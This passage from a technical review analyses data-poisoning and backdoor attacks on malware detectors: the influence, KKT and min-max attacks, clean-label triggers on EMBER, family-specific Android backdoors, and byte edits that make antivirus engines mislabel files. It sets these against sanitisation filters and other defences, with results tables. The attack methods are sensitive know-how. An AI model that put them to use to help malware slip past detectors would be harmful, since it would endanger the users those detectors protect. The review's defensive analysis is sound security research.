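$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}} = - g^{\top} H^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial \theta \, \partial \tilde{x}}$$

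Here $\ell$ is the loss on the single sample, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on $T$. From right to left, the factors describe how moving the sample changes the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$, how far $\theta$ shifts in response, and how that shift changes the loss on $T$. The attack moves the sample in the direction that increases the loss on $T$. If the sample leaves the feasible set, the attack moves it to the nearest point inside. Each step is slow, mostly because of $H^{-1}$, and the search can stop at a poor local maximum.

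The **KKT attack** gets its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any solution to a constrained optimisation problem of this kind must meet. It works backwards from the model that the attacker wants the defender to end up with. The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters $\theta_d$ with a high error on the target files, then looks for poison that makes training arrive at them. Training stops where the pushes of all the samples cancel out, so, leaving aside regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the poison has to satisfy

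$$\sum_{(x, y) \in D} \nabla_{\theta} \, \ell(\theta_d; x, y) + \sum_{(x, y) \in P} \nabla_{\theta} \, \ell(\theta_d; x, y) = 0$$

Since $\theta_d$ is fixed, the first sum is a constant. If the classifier is linear and the filter is convex, standard software can easily find the two poisoned samples once the attacker has chosen how many copies of each to use.

A few percent of poison will never make training prefer a decoy model that fits the clean data very poorly. Koh and colleagues obtain candidate decoys by adding some target files with flipped labels to the clean data and training on the mixture. They choose files that the clean model already fits badly, so the flipped labels agree fairly well with that model and the decoy doesn't have to depart far from the clean data. They also found that aiming at a very bad model and falling short sometimes did more damage than reaching a less bad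 one.

Decoys also help the attacker get past the loss filter. That filter's feasible set depends on the trained model, which doesn't exist when the attacker is choosing the poison. But if the attack works, the trained model will be close to the decoy $\theta_d$, so the attacker can require the poison to have a low loss under $\theta_d$.

The **min–max attack** replaces the loss on the target files with the loss on the training data, which is reasonable if the two come from the same source. The attacker then tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower, which turns the two-level problem into a game that is much easier to solve. In each round, the attacker adds the permitted sample that the current model fits worst, and the model adjusts. In an earlier version by Steinhardt and colleagues, samples chosen for their high loss could keep it, so the loss filter could catch them.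 Koh and colleagues fixed this by also requiring the samples to have a low loss under the decoy parameters.

### Results on emails and film reviews

The main tests trained a linear support vector machine on word counts from two text collections. The task was to recognise spam in the Enron collection and to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones in IMDB. A third test used handwritten digits in ten classes. The attacker added 3% poison, and the defender removed 5% of each class using one of five filters (sphere, slab, loss, singular value decomposition or nearest neighbours). Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately against the same poison and judged an attack by its result against the most effective filter.

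| Dataset | Clean training samples | Features | Test error, no attack | Test error after poisoning and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 4,137 | 511 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

The same kinds of filter defeated every existing attack that the researchers tried, none of which was designed to evade all five. In two of their comparisons, the attack was designed to evade some filters, but others still caught much of its poison. An influence attack on the emails was designed to pass the sphere and slab filters but didn't concentrate its poison, and it couldn't raise the error above 11% against the loss filter or the one based on singular value decomposition. A min–max attack without decoy parameters raised it to only 10.0% against the loss filter.

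This is fairly strong evidence that sanitising fails against white-box attackers, which is the second half of Li and colleagues' claim, and that such attackers succeed by avoiding conspicuous changes.

Computation was not much of an obstacle. On the emails, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach an error of 17% using a graphics processor, while the KKT attack reached the same error in 27 seconds without one. The min–max attack took 28 minutes to try its first decoy, which gave an error of 23.0%. The IMDB collection was too large for the influence attack but not for the other two.

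The attacks did less damage on the two image datasets for which Steinhardt and colleagues had guaranteed good results, the ones and sevens and a set of dog and fish photographs. So how much damage an attacker can do despite a filter depends heavily on the data, and we can't infer the cap for a malware detector from results on emails.

### How much of this the attacker really has to know

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data, the features, the learning algorithm and its settings, and how the filters work. This is nearly a white-box attacker in Li and colleagues' scheme. Unlimited queries to the detector would add little, since the attacker can train a copy of it. None of the scheme's five numbers represents knowledge of the test data.

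Koh and colleagues assume this much on purpose, because a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They then took some of the knowledge away. When the attacker couldn't see the test emails and used the training emails in their place, the errors were:

| Attack | Test error, test emails known | Test error, test emails unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
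| Min–max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

Even the weakest of these attacks more than triples the error. Koh and colleagues also expect that an attacker with a large, similar collection of emails would not need the defender's own, because the attacks depend mainly on an average of the clean data. If they are right, keeping the training data secret would offer little protection.

The attacks generally still worked when the attacker was wrong about the strength of regularisation, the optimisation algorithm or the loss function, and the min–max attack was usually the least affected. The exception was the loss filter, which hindered all three attacks when the defender used a different algorithm or loss function. The attacker had calculated that the poison would have a low loss, but some of it had a higher loss under the defender's actual model. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to leave a bigger margin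 below the threshold, which would presumably reduce the damage the poison does.

The attacker didn't need to know which of the five filters the defender would use, since the same poison was meant to pass them all. Keeping the choice of a standard filter secret is therefore weak protection. The two failed variants suggest that an unfamiliar kind of filter would be harder to prepare for. The attacker needed only a list of the usual filters here, which is another reason to be careful with the 0 or 1 that records whether an attacker knows the defence.

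According to Koh and colleagues, stronger regularisation can make poisoning more damaging, even though it limits how far any single sample can move the model. With the loss they use, a sample stops influencing the model once the model fits it well. A heavily regularised model may never fit the poison that well, so the poison keeps influencing it.

### From emails to malware

None of these data are malware, and some of the differences make the attacker's job easier than it would be against a malware classifier. Almost any set of word counts corresponds to an email that someone could send, even if it reads as nonsense, but many malware feature vectors match no working program. Koh and colleagues' attacker also chooses the label of every poisoned sample, which few malware authors can do. The attacks also raise the error on all inputs, which ordinary testing would reveal.

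A malware author usually wants only to get particular malware accepted while the detector otherwise works normally. Sasaki and co-workers designed a poisoning attack for this purpose in 2019. As Kozák and Jureček describe it, the attacker selects the malware to protect, solves an optimisation problem to obtain the poison, and adds it to the training set. One term in the problem keeps the poison similar to benign data, which makes it harder to detect but doesn't guarantee that it will pass any particular filter.

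Narisada, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Stronger Targeted Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Detection*, guaranteed that the poison would pass the filter by treating the filter as a constraint. They attacked a logistic regression detector protected by a sphere filter that removed 15% of the training points. Kozák and Jureček describe the paper's two algorithms. The first searches among the points the filter would keep for poison that minimises a validation loss. Koh's attacker maximises loss instead, and the difference is presumably because the validation files here include the chosen malware with the label the attacker wants it to get. The second algorithm combines this search with label flipping. Both evaded the filter.

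The stronger algorithm succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker added 15% poison, compared with 85% for Sasaki's attack at the same rate, and it was about 1,000 times faster. That gap is between two attack algorithms, so it does not measure how much protection the filter gave. Still, the filter clearly failed. It removed enough points to eliminate most of the poison if the poisoned points had been the ones farthest from the centre.

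Koh and colleagues' theorem covers the combination of logistic regression and the sphere filter. As long as the filter stays fixed, an attacker can repeat just two distinct poisoned vectors inside the sphere to produce any model that thousands of different ones could produce. The theorem doesn't extend to the decision trees of the EMBER baseline, so those may be harder to steer with a few repeated samples.

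The evidence on malware is weaker than a 91% success rate suggests. Poisoning 15% of EMBER's 600,000 labelled files would mean planting 90,000 files, whereas the SBV backdoor on Android needed the equivalent of about 30. Sasaki's attack also allowed the error on other files to rise by up to 10%, which an attentive developer might notice. The sphere is one of the simplest filters available, so its failure is weak evidence that a combination of several kinds of filter would fail too.

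The attacker also has to turn the resulting feature vectors into working files, which Kozák and Jureček call the critical challenge for attacks that manipulate features. These changes may have side effects that move a file back outside the sphere. The stronger algorithm also flips labels, so the attacker needs some control over them. In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that many attacks on malware detectors are impractical because they assume the attacker knows a great deal.

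## Do filters catch poisoned files whose labels are correct?

The filter-evading attacks by Koh, Narisada and their colleagues need between 3% and 15% poison, and the attacker must control at least some of the labels. A clean-label backdoor usually needs less poison. It also needs no control over labels, because the attacker hides the trigger in harmless programs that antivirus engines correctly label benign.

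*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* describes an attack that uses correctly labeled poisoned files against Windows, PDF and Android detectors. Several later papers defend against it or try to improve on it.

### How the attacker chooses a trigger

The attacker wants a trigger made of features that strongly affect the classifier's decisions. SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, estimates this effect by splitting the classifier's raw score for a file $x$ into a constant and one contribution per feature:

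$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

A positive $\phi_j$ pushes the score towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign". Summing the absolute values of a feature's contributions over many files shows how heavily the classifier relies on that feature.

The attacker also has to choose a value for each feature. Rare values give the attacker a lot of control because few clean files contradict the pattern. If no other software has a particular combination of values, every training file with that combination comes from the attacker and has a benign label. The attacker can instead use fairly common values that push the classifier only weakly in either direction, so the poison has little existing evidence to overcome. I'll call these the rare-value and weak-evidence triggers. In both, the attacker chooses each feature's value separately, so after three or four features no ordinary file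 matches the trigger.

In a third version, called "Combined" in the paper, the attacker avoids this by adding only values that are common among the benign files that already have all the earlier ones. The finished combination therefore exists in real software. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of clean files matched it, which leaves a filter much less to find.

### Why the labels stay correct

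The poisoned programs are benign, because the trigger changes details that don't make a program malicious, such as version numbers, the number of writable sections and the file's size. The researchers tested this by trying to add triggers to 100 benign and 100 malicious Windows programs and running the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Their tool added one trigger to 75 of the benign programs and another to 67, and the sandbox classified all of them as benign. Two commercial antivirus programs didn't change any of the benign labels either.

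The tool failed to alter about as many malicious programs as benign ones, mostly because the files it failed on were already larger than the trigger required. Of the malicious programs it did alter, between 61% and 66% still behaved maliciously. These limits inconvenience the attacker, but probably not seriously, because a malware author can design a program to fit the trigger.

Most of EMBER's features can't be set directly, because they come from hashing. The researchers could change only 17 features in arbitrary programs without affecting the others.

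### How often the backdoor worked

The highest success rates come from an attacker who can change any feature. With a trigger of eight features, EMBER's tree-based classifier accepted the following shares of malware that it would otherwise have detected:

| Poison rate | Poisoned files | Rare-value trigger | Weak-evidence trigger | Blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1,500 | 68% | 69% | 50% |
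| 0.5% | 3,000 | 79% | 90% | 63% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 85% | 97% | 76% |
| 2% | 12,000 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 82% |

Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With 16 features, even the blended trigger succeeded 99% of the time at the lowest poison rate.

Taking away some of the attacker's knowledge made less difference than restricting the features. These results are all for the same classifier:

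| What the attacker knows | Features the attacker can change | Poison rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the filter | Any | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| Only 20% of the training data | Any | 1% | About 4 points lower |
| Has to use a neural network as a surrogate | Any | 1% | About 82% |
| Everything except the filter | 17 | 1% | 44% |
| Can only query the classifier | 17 | 1% | 55% |
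| Has to use a surrogate | 17 | 1% | 45% |
| Has to use a surrogate and 20% of the data | 17 | 1% | About 11% |
| Has to use a surrogate and 20% of the data | 17 | 4% | About 40% |

An attacker who can only query the classifier shouldn't do better than one who knows everything about it, so differences of ten points in this table may well be noise. The last two rows also use the blended trigger, which is weaker with so few features. Not all of the drop in those rows comes from having less data.

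The attack also worked on other file types. It succeeded 79% of the time against a PDF detector at a 1.5% poison rate, and 57% of the time against Drebin at a 2% rate. Against Drebin, it used only the hardware and permission entries in the app's manifest.

### What the standard filters caught

The researchers ran their three filters on EMBER with 6,000 poisoned files, whose triggers used only the 17 changeable features. The attacker didn't design the triggers to evade any particular filter, but the defender knew that the attacker would choose important features.

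| Filter | Success, rare-value trigger | Success, weak-evidence trigger | Success, blended trigger | Blended poison removed | Clean benign files removed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 44% | 17% | – | – |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 26% | 29% | 16% | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 29% | 33% | 21% | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 0.8% | 0.8% | 16% | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest found all 6,000 poisoned files with the rare-value or weak-evidence trigger and practically stopped both attacks. Against the blended trigger, it removed 3.4% of the poison and about 3% of the clean benign files, barely better than choosing files at random. The other two filters did worse than random and increased the poison's share of the benign class. Clustering removed 27% of the poison but 38% of the clean benign files, and spectral signatures removed 5% of the poison but 15%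 of the clean benign files.

We would expect this if the blended trigger makes a program look more typical than average, because a filter that removes unusual files would then tend to remove clean files and keep the poisoned ones.

Making the attack stealthier makes the backdoor much weaker. Even without a filter, only 17% of the malware got through. The results are also unstable. On a neural network, spectral signatures cut the blended trigger's success from 15% to 3%, but they removed 904 of the 6,000 poisoned files, about as many as random removal would have. Most of the drop may therefore have come from retraining on a slightly different dataset.

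### Nested training

*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for clean-label backdoors on EMBER. The method, nested training, uses an ensemble of models trained on different subsets of the data. It relies on poisoned files being unusually sensitive to noise in their features, presumably because a small random change can break the trigger, and without the trigger the backdoored model is less likely to classify the file as benign.

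The method removed most of the poisoned files and raised the detection rate for malware carrying the trigger from 3.4% to 93.2%. The attacker had not adapted the poison to this filter.

However, Ho and colleagues also found that the trigger often fooled classifiers trained on clean data. With clean data, detection was 3.6% before nested training and again 93.2% after it. Poisoning therefore made almost no difference to the attack's success, which came from ordinary evasion. Since the clean data had no poison to remove, some other effect of nested training must explain the improvement there, and may explain much of it in the poisoned case too. The 93.2% detection rate, though good for the defender, is therefore a poor measure of how well the filter finds poison.

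The same problem probably affects some of the earlier results. With a 16-feature blended trigger, the original attack on a neural network succeeded 88% of the time at a 0.5% poison rate and 89% at 2%. If poisoning were responsible for most of that success, quadrupling the poison rate should have helped more. By contrast, the attack on the tree-based classifier clearly got stronger as the poison rate rose.

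*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) says that nested training also takes a lot of computation and makes the resulting classifier less accurate. Three of its authors had worked on nested training.

### A filter built around the attack

Severi and colleagues proposed a different filter in their 2024 paper. It doesn't need verified clean data and works with any type of classifier:

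1. The defender uses a decision tree to find the most important features, 16 of them for EMBER.
2. An algorithm groups the benign-labelled files into clusters that are similar on those features.
3. The defender trains a classifier on the largest cluster and all the malicious files, assuming that neither contains poison.
4. The defender measures the classifier's average loss on every other cluster, adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, and retrains.
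5. After repeating this until 80% of the clusters are in the training data, the defender discards the rest.

Files with the same trigger values should end up in the same few clusters. A classifier that has not yet learned the backdoor should fit those clusters badly, so they should be among the last added to the training set.

A refined version also measures how much the loss on a cluster $C_i$ changes once the classifier trains on it:

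$$\Delta_i = \text{loss}_{\text{after}}(C_i) - \text{loss}_{\text{before}}(C_i)$$

The files in a poisoned cluster share one pattern that is easy to learn, so the cluster's loss should fall abruptly. The defender calculates the average and standard deviation of the changes in loss across clusters, then removes any cluster whose change differs from the average by about two standard deviations or more.

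The tests used 60,000 files, a tenth of EMBER's labelled data. This table shows attack success before and after the refined filter was applied. The middle column averages the rare-value and weak-evidence triggers.

| Poison rate | Rare-value and weak-evidence triggers | Blended trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% → 5.6% | 3.9% → 1.4% |
| 1% | 34.3% → 6.5% | 9.1% → 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% → 6.4% | 19.2% → 1.5% |
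| 4% | 98.7% → 7.0% | 49.0% → 1.5% |

This filter clearly improves on the three standard ones because it works against the blended trigger even at 4% poison. The simpler version, which always stops at 80% of clusters, let through more of the poison with the blended trigger. It gave similar results for the other triggers, except at 2% poison, where 21% of attacks still succeeded.

The filter discards some clean data. The simpler version removes a fifth of the clusters, but probably less than a fifth of the files, since the largest cluster usually holds at least half of the training data. When trained on the data that the refined filter kept, the classifier wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of benign files.

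To save that data, Severi and colleagues also tried "patching" suspicious files instead of removing them, replacing the values of the most important features with values from files the filter had accepted. Classifiers trained on patched data wrongly flagged 1.6% to 1.8% of benign files, so removal seems to cause three to five extra false alarms per thousand. But patching was a poor defence on EMBER, where at 1% poison it raised the blended trigger's success from 9% to 36%. This is possibly because patching scrambles useful features but leaves parts of the trigger intact, so the classifier relies more on those parts.

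The good results depend on the defender knowing a lot about the attack. The filter assumes that all the poison has benign labels, that the trigger uses important features, and that poisoned files form small clusters. The tested attacks fit all three assumptions. Other researchers and some of the filter's designers had published these attacks before the filter existed, so the attacker knew nothing about it. If many poisoned files fell into the largest cluster, the filter would accept them at the start.

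Severi and colleagues accept that an attacker could design an attack to evade their method. They suggest mixing important and unimportant features, so that the poison no longer clusters on the 16 features the defender examines. They expect this to weaken the backdoor as well, but they didn't test how much.

### A backdoor for one malware family

The attacks described so far are meant to protect any malware that carries the trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to protect their competitors. The researchers designed an Android attack whose trigger works only in combination with characteristics that the attacker's own malware family already shares. They expected such a backdoor to leave fewer signs in the trained model.

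The attacker looks for a set of features $m$ that solves

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 L_{\text{own}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{benign}} + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

All the losses are computed on files that carry the trigger. $L_{\text{own}}$ is small if the classifier accepts the attacker's malware, $L_{\text{other}}$ is small if it still detects everyone else's, and $L_{\text{benign}}$ is small if it still accepts benign apps. The last term in the formula keeps the trigger short. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the classifier. The formula has no term for a filter, so this attacker doesn't know or use the defence either.

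Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 149,534 apps with Drebin-style features and a neural network. Poison made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps, all benign and correctly labelled. These are five of the ten families they tried:

| Family the attacker protects | Its own malware accepted | Other malware accepted if it carries the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% |
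| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% |

The backdoor was not very selective for Cussul and Tencentprotect, because those families closely resemble other malware. Performance on ordinary files stayed about the same for all ten families.

The attack worked without perfect knowledge. An attacker with only 10% of the training data succeeded 95% of the time for Mobisec, 75% for Leadbolt and 49% for Tencentprotect. Using a much smaller or larger neural network as the surrogate still gave success rates of at least 90%. The attack also worked with triggers built from pieces of code taken from real benign apps. This limited the triggers to 2,171 of the 10,000 features and added some unwanted ones, but between 79% and 93% of the attacker's malware still evaded detection.

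Yang and colleagues tested four defences, but only one, activation clustering, examines the training data. It splits each class into two groups according to the neural network's internal responses, and treats a class as poisoned if one group is much smaller than the other. It flagged the malware class every time, although that class contained no poison. It also flagged the benign class in two of three clean datasets and two of three poisoned ones. The method doesn't work on these data, and it would fail even without a selective backdoor.

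The strongest results concern MNTD, which inspects trained models instead of files. The defender trains thousands of models with and without random backdoors, then trains another classifier to tell them apart. Its score is the chance that it ranks a backdoored model above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MNTD scored 0.92 against the blended trigger on EMBER and 0.96 against an ordinary Android backdoor, but only 0.52 to 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle. The gap between the EMBER and Jigsaw Puzzle results may be partly due to the amount of poison, which was 4% for EMBER and at most 0.2% for Jigsaw Puzzle.

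MNTD can't clean a training set because it doesn't identify the poisoned files. But its success against the blended trigger suggests that a defender may be able to detect a backdoor in the finished model even when the usual filters miss it, and then refuse to deploy the model.

It is unclear whether an ordinary filter would catch Jigsaw Puzzle's 100 poisoned apps. Its triggers contain 17 to 47 features and the average benign app has about 50, so adding one of the largest triggers could nearly double an average app's feature count. The sphere filter gives high scores to apps with many rare features. Yang and colleagues consider triggers of this size unremarkable because some benign apps have up to 182 features, but they didn't test a distance filter or an isolation forest.

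### Trading success against detection

Utomo and colleagues measured the trade-off between stealth and success in 2026 and found that stealth can reduce success much less than the original attack suggested. In that attack, the blended trigger had a 17% success rate, while the others exceeded 40%. Utomo and colleagues kept the trigger features fixed, compared eight ways of choosing their values, and checked how many poisoned files an isolation forest would catch.

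They also varied which benign programs the attacker poisons. Following earlier work by Wang and co-workers, they tried programs whose features already resemble malware. These are hard to classify correctly without the trigger, so the classifier learns to rely on the trigger more. On EMBER2024, the rare-value trigger succeeded 16% of the time when the attacker poisoned randomly chosen programs and 99% of the time when the attacker poisoned malware-like ones.

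The table shows results with 1% poison and malware-like programs. "Caught" is the share of poisoned files that the isolation forest flagged.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, success | EMBER 2018, caught | EMBER2024, success | EMBER2024, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Weak evidence | 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended | 87% | 0% | 72% | 2.6% |
| Weak evidence, often found together | 79% | 1.1% | 99% | 10% |
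| 95th percentile of each feature | 94% | 6.3% | 93% | 29% |
| Copied from typical benign files | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Utomo and colleagues recommend the fourth and fifth rows as the best compromises. But on EMBER 2018 the blended trigger from the original attack did better than the fourth row on both measures. The averages come from only three runs, and some varied by almost 20 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

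Results were broadly similar for the other two standard filters. Clustering caught 64% to 77% of the files with rare or weak-evidence values and 27% to 44% of those with the two recommended triggers. Spectral signatures caught 59% to 98% of the first group and 1% to 10% of the second.

These attackers chose values without consulting the filter, so they count as not knowing it. But an attacker who reads the results and picks the best row learns something useful about standard filters, even without knowing which one a company uses.

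The study's main weakness is that Utomo and colleagues didn't remove the flagged files and retrain the classifier, so they measured the attack's success only without filtering. For the 95th-percentile trigger on EMBER 2018, about 1,120 of the 1,200 poisoned files would have passed the filter, so the backdoor would probably have survived. The outcome is harder to predict on EMBER2024, where the filter would have removed nearly a third of the poisoned files. They also worked only with feature vectors, without building the corresponding programs, and didn't test nested training or the 2024 cluster filter.

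### Grey-box attackers again

None of the attackers in these experiments used knowledge of the filter, so they are all grey-box attackers in Li and colleagues' scheme. The weakest attacker in the original study had a fifth of the training data, a surrogate model of the wrong type and the public feature set, which is roughly (0.2, 0, 1, 0, 0) in that scheme. If sanitising worked against grey-box attackers in general, it should have stopped most of these attackers.

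The filter's success depended on the trigger. The isolation forest removed every poisoned file with a rare-value trigger and almost none with a blended one, although both attackers had the same knowledge. The claim that filtering fails against attackers who know the pipeline is therefore too broad. Some filters stop some grey-box attacks, but a defender can't predict which ones from the attacker's knowledge alone.

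An attacker does not need to know the filter's details because most standard filters look for unusual files. Making the poison look ordinary is a sensible strategy against all of these, and it requires little more than a collection of benign software. The 2024 cluster filter is harder to evade because it looks for signs of this particular attack. Its results are the best evidence here for the claim about grey-box attackers, but it has been tested only against attacks that its designers already knew.

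The evidence that filters miss these files is stronger than the evidence that the missed files harm the classifier. In the tests where EMBER's tree-based classifier was retrained after standard filtering, the blended trigger succeeded at most 21% of the time. Utomo and colleagues found much higher rates, but with unfiltered data.

All these attackers also knew the classifier's features. Hiding features from the attacker badly weakened StingRay, and it might weaken these backdoors just as much. In that case, keeping the features secret would provide most of the defender's protection, and it would be unclear how much the filter added.

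## What happens when a detector is retrained on incoming files labelled by antivirus engines?

The backdoor attackers in the previous section did not change the labels. In a working pipeline, an attacker can often change them too, because they come from antivirus engines, and anyone can submit a file to those engines and see the verdict.

Developers can't avoid this by training once on a carefully checked dataset, because software changes too quickly. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a four-year collection of Google Play apps in which 85% of the distinct strings in later apps never appear in the year of training data. According to *Trident* (2026), the usual remedy is to retrain periodically on new samples labelled by experts, which is slow and expensive. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware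 samples a day, so machines have to label nearly all of them.

Each retraining gives the attacker another chance to poison the detector. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 poisoned files before every monthly update and a filter catches 95% of them. Fifty get into the training data each month, and if the developer keeps old data, 600 will have accumulated after a year. The proportion of poisoned files may not rise, since clean files accumulate too, but the attacker can test each new version of the detector and adjust the next batch.

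### A pipeline that can refuse files

The *Gray-Box* experiment models one round of this process. The researchers divided a collection of Windows files into four parts:

- The training set $D_T$ (40%) trains the first detector.
- The ingestion set $D_I$ (20%) stands for newly arriving files.
- The oracle set $D_O$ (20%) trains the models that label those new files.
- The holdout set $D_H$ (20%) is for the final test, and neither side sees it earlier.

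The oracle is a group of three tree-based models, which do the job that antivirus engines do in other pipelines. One model examines byte statistics, another examines text strings and imported libraries, and another examines the file's structure. The labelling rule $\Gamma$ returns 0 (benign) or 1 (malicious) if all three agree, and $\perp$ (no label) if they don't. With $D_P$ for the attacker's files, the next training set is

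$$D'_T = D_T \cup \{(x, \Gamma(x)) : x \in D_I \cup D_P, \; \Gamma(x) \neq \perp\}$$

Files without a label stay out and may go to an analyst.

The attacker knows which features the defender uses but has neither the defender's training set nor the detector. The attacker trains a random forest on public data as a proxy, then adds imports and sections from benign programs to malware until the proxy classifies it as benign. The attacker hopes $\Gamma$ will also label these files benign.

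To measure the damage, the researchers simply assumed that every poisoned file got a benign label:

| Import injections | Section injections | Poison rate | Malware detected | Benign files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 2.9% | 86.0% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 2 | 5.8% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 5.2% | 93.5% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.7% | 93.0% | 1.9% |
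| 8 | 8 | 6.7% | 93.1% | 2.0% |

The researchers emphasise the second row, where the smallest change to the files did the most harm. But false alarms also fell in that row, from 3.2% to 0.9%. The chance that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one barely changed, from 0.9922 to 0.9918, while the threshold above which it flags a file rose from 0.60 to 0.79. A developer who lowered the threshold would probably recover most of the lost detections, so the attack did much less damage than the drop of nearly nine points suggests.

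Two import injections changed the proxy's verdict on only 2.9% of the malware, whereas it had already missed about 30% without any changes. With correct labels, the same poisoned files did no noticeable harm, so the wrong labels seem to have mattered far more than the alterations.

The 95.6% filtering rate mentioned earlier is for the files with eight injections of each kind. The structural model caught 94.2% by itself, so the case for combining models is weaker than the overall figure suggests. The researchers give no filtering rate for the two-import files, though they describe import injections as highly detectable. They also don't report how well a detector performed after retraining on the filtered data.

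The oracle had an important advantage because it learned from data the attacker never touched. In a pipeline that runs for years, the developer has to update the oracle too. If the oracle learns from files it accepted earlier, any poison among them can make it more lenient. The experiment covers only one round, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Making antivirus engines mislabel files

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* describes an attack called Bi-Iocane, in which the attacker first ensures that files will be mislabelled. It works because an antivirus engine's verdict often depends on a short byte pattern that matches a known signature, while a learned detector usually combines evidence from the whole file, so changing a few bytes barely affects it. An attacker can therefore change the engine's verdict while leaving the file almost unchanged in the detector's feature space.

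The attacker finds the bytes that determine a file's label by altering parts of the file and scanning it again. Changing those bytes in malware can get it labelled benign, and copying them into a harmless program can get it labelled malicious. The altered files still have a valid Windows format, so a feature extractor processes them normally.

The researchers tried this on 13 antivirus engines. They got an average of 91% of malicious files labelled benign by changing less than 0.01% of each file. Their success rate was lowest against Microsoft Defender, at 83%. For ten of the engines, they also found byte patterns that got 86% of benign files labelled malicious.

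They then trained eight detectors on 70% of a collection of 241,070 files. One used EMBER-style statistics, MalConv and MalConv2 used raw bytes, and PE-Miner used the file's structure. OpcodeTransformer used instruction sequences, MalGraph used a graph of the program, and IMCFN and InceptionV3 treated the file as a picture. The attacker knew nothing about any of the detectors.

The researchers targeted 60 files, 30 malicious and 30 benign. For each file, they added altered copies, each slightly different, to the training data with the wrong label. The attack succeeded if the retrained detector misclassified the original file. Labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from all 13 engines, where a file was labelled malicious if any engine flagged it.

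| Copies per target | Poison rate, all 60 targets | Attack success, Defender labels | Attack success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 98% | 92% |

The paper's headline poison rate of 0.06% is *per target*, and the attack on all 60 targets took a rate of 3.7%. Attacks on single targets needed much less. With labels from 13 engines, five altered copies of the WannaCry ransomware made four of the eight detectors accept the original, and 100 copies made all eight accept it. For the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus product, five copies made six detectors flag it, and 100 made all eight do so. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 points on ordinary files, so routine testing would probably not reveal the attack.

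The evidence is weaker for VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines. The researchers submitted 30 altered benign programs, and the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9, which demonstrates a risk that harmless software will be blocked. For 30 altered malicious files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still too many for a benign label, which generally requires few or no detections. Getting malware accepted on VirusTotal is therefore plausible but has not yet been demonstrated.

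Lan and colleagues had already shown that a similar attack works on Android labels. They added a small file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious to 160 harmless apps, in a place that common feature extractors ignore. VirusTotal's engines flagged all 160 apps, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each one. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps without the extra file, and no engine flagged any of them. Unlike Bi-Iocane, their attack requires knowing what the feature extractors ignore.

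### Six defences

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* tests six defences against 100 copies per target. Five of them removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. These were the spectral, sphere-and-slab and loss filters, Beatrix and SCAn. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations among a neural network's internal responses, and SCAn tests statistically whether the samples in a class look like a mixture of two groups. The sixth, partitioned training, divides the data into five parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. It can guarantee a correct result if the poison reaches few enough of the models.

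| Defence | Average attack success, Defender labels | Average attack success, 13-engine labels | Largest reduction on one detector, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% | – |
| Spectral signatures | 94.2% | 87.1% | MalConv, 88% → 73% |
| Sphere and slab | 92.3% | 85.0% | MalConv, 88% → 70% |
| Beatrix | 90.2% | 84.6% | MalConv, 88% → 70% |
| Loss filter | 90.0% | 82.9% | IMCFN, 100% → 55% |
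| SCAn | 94.0% | 84.8% | MalGraph, 90% → 67% |
| Partitioned training | 90.4% | 86.6% | MalGraph, 90% → 74% |

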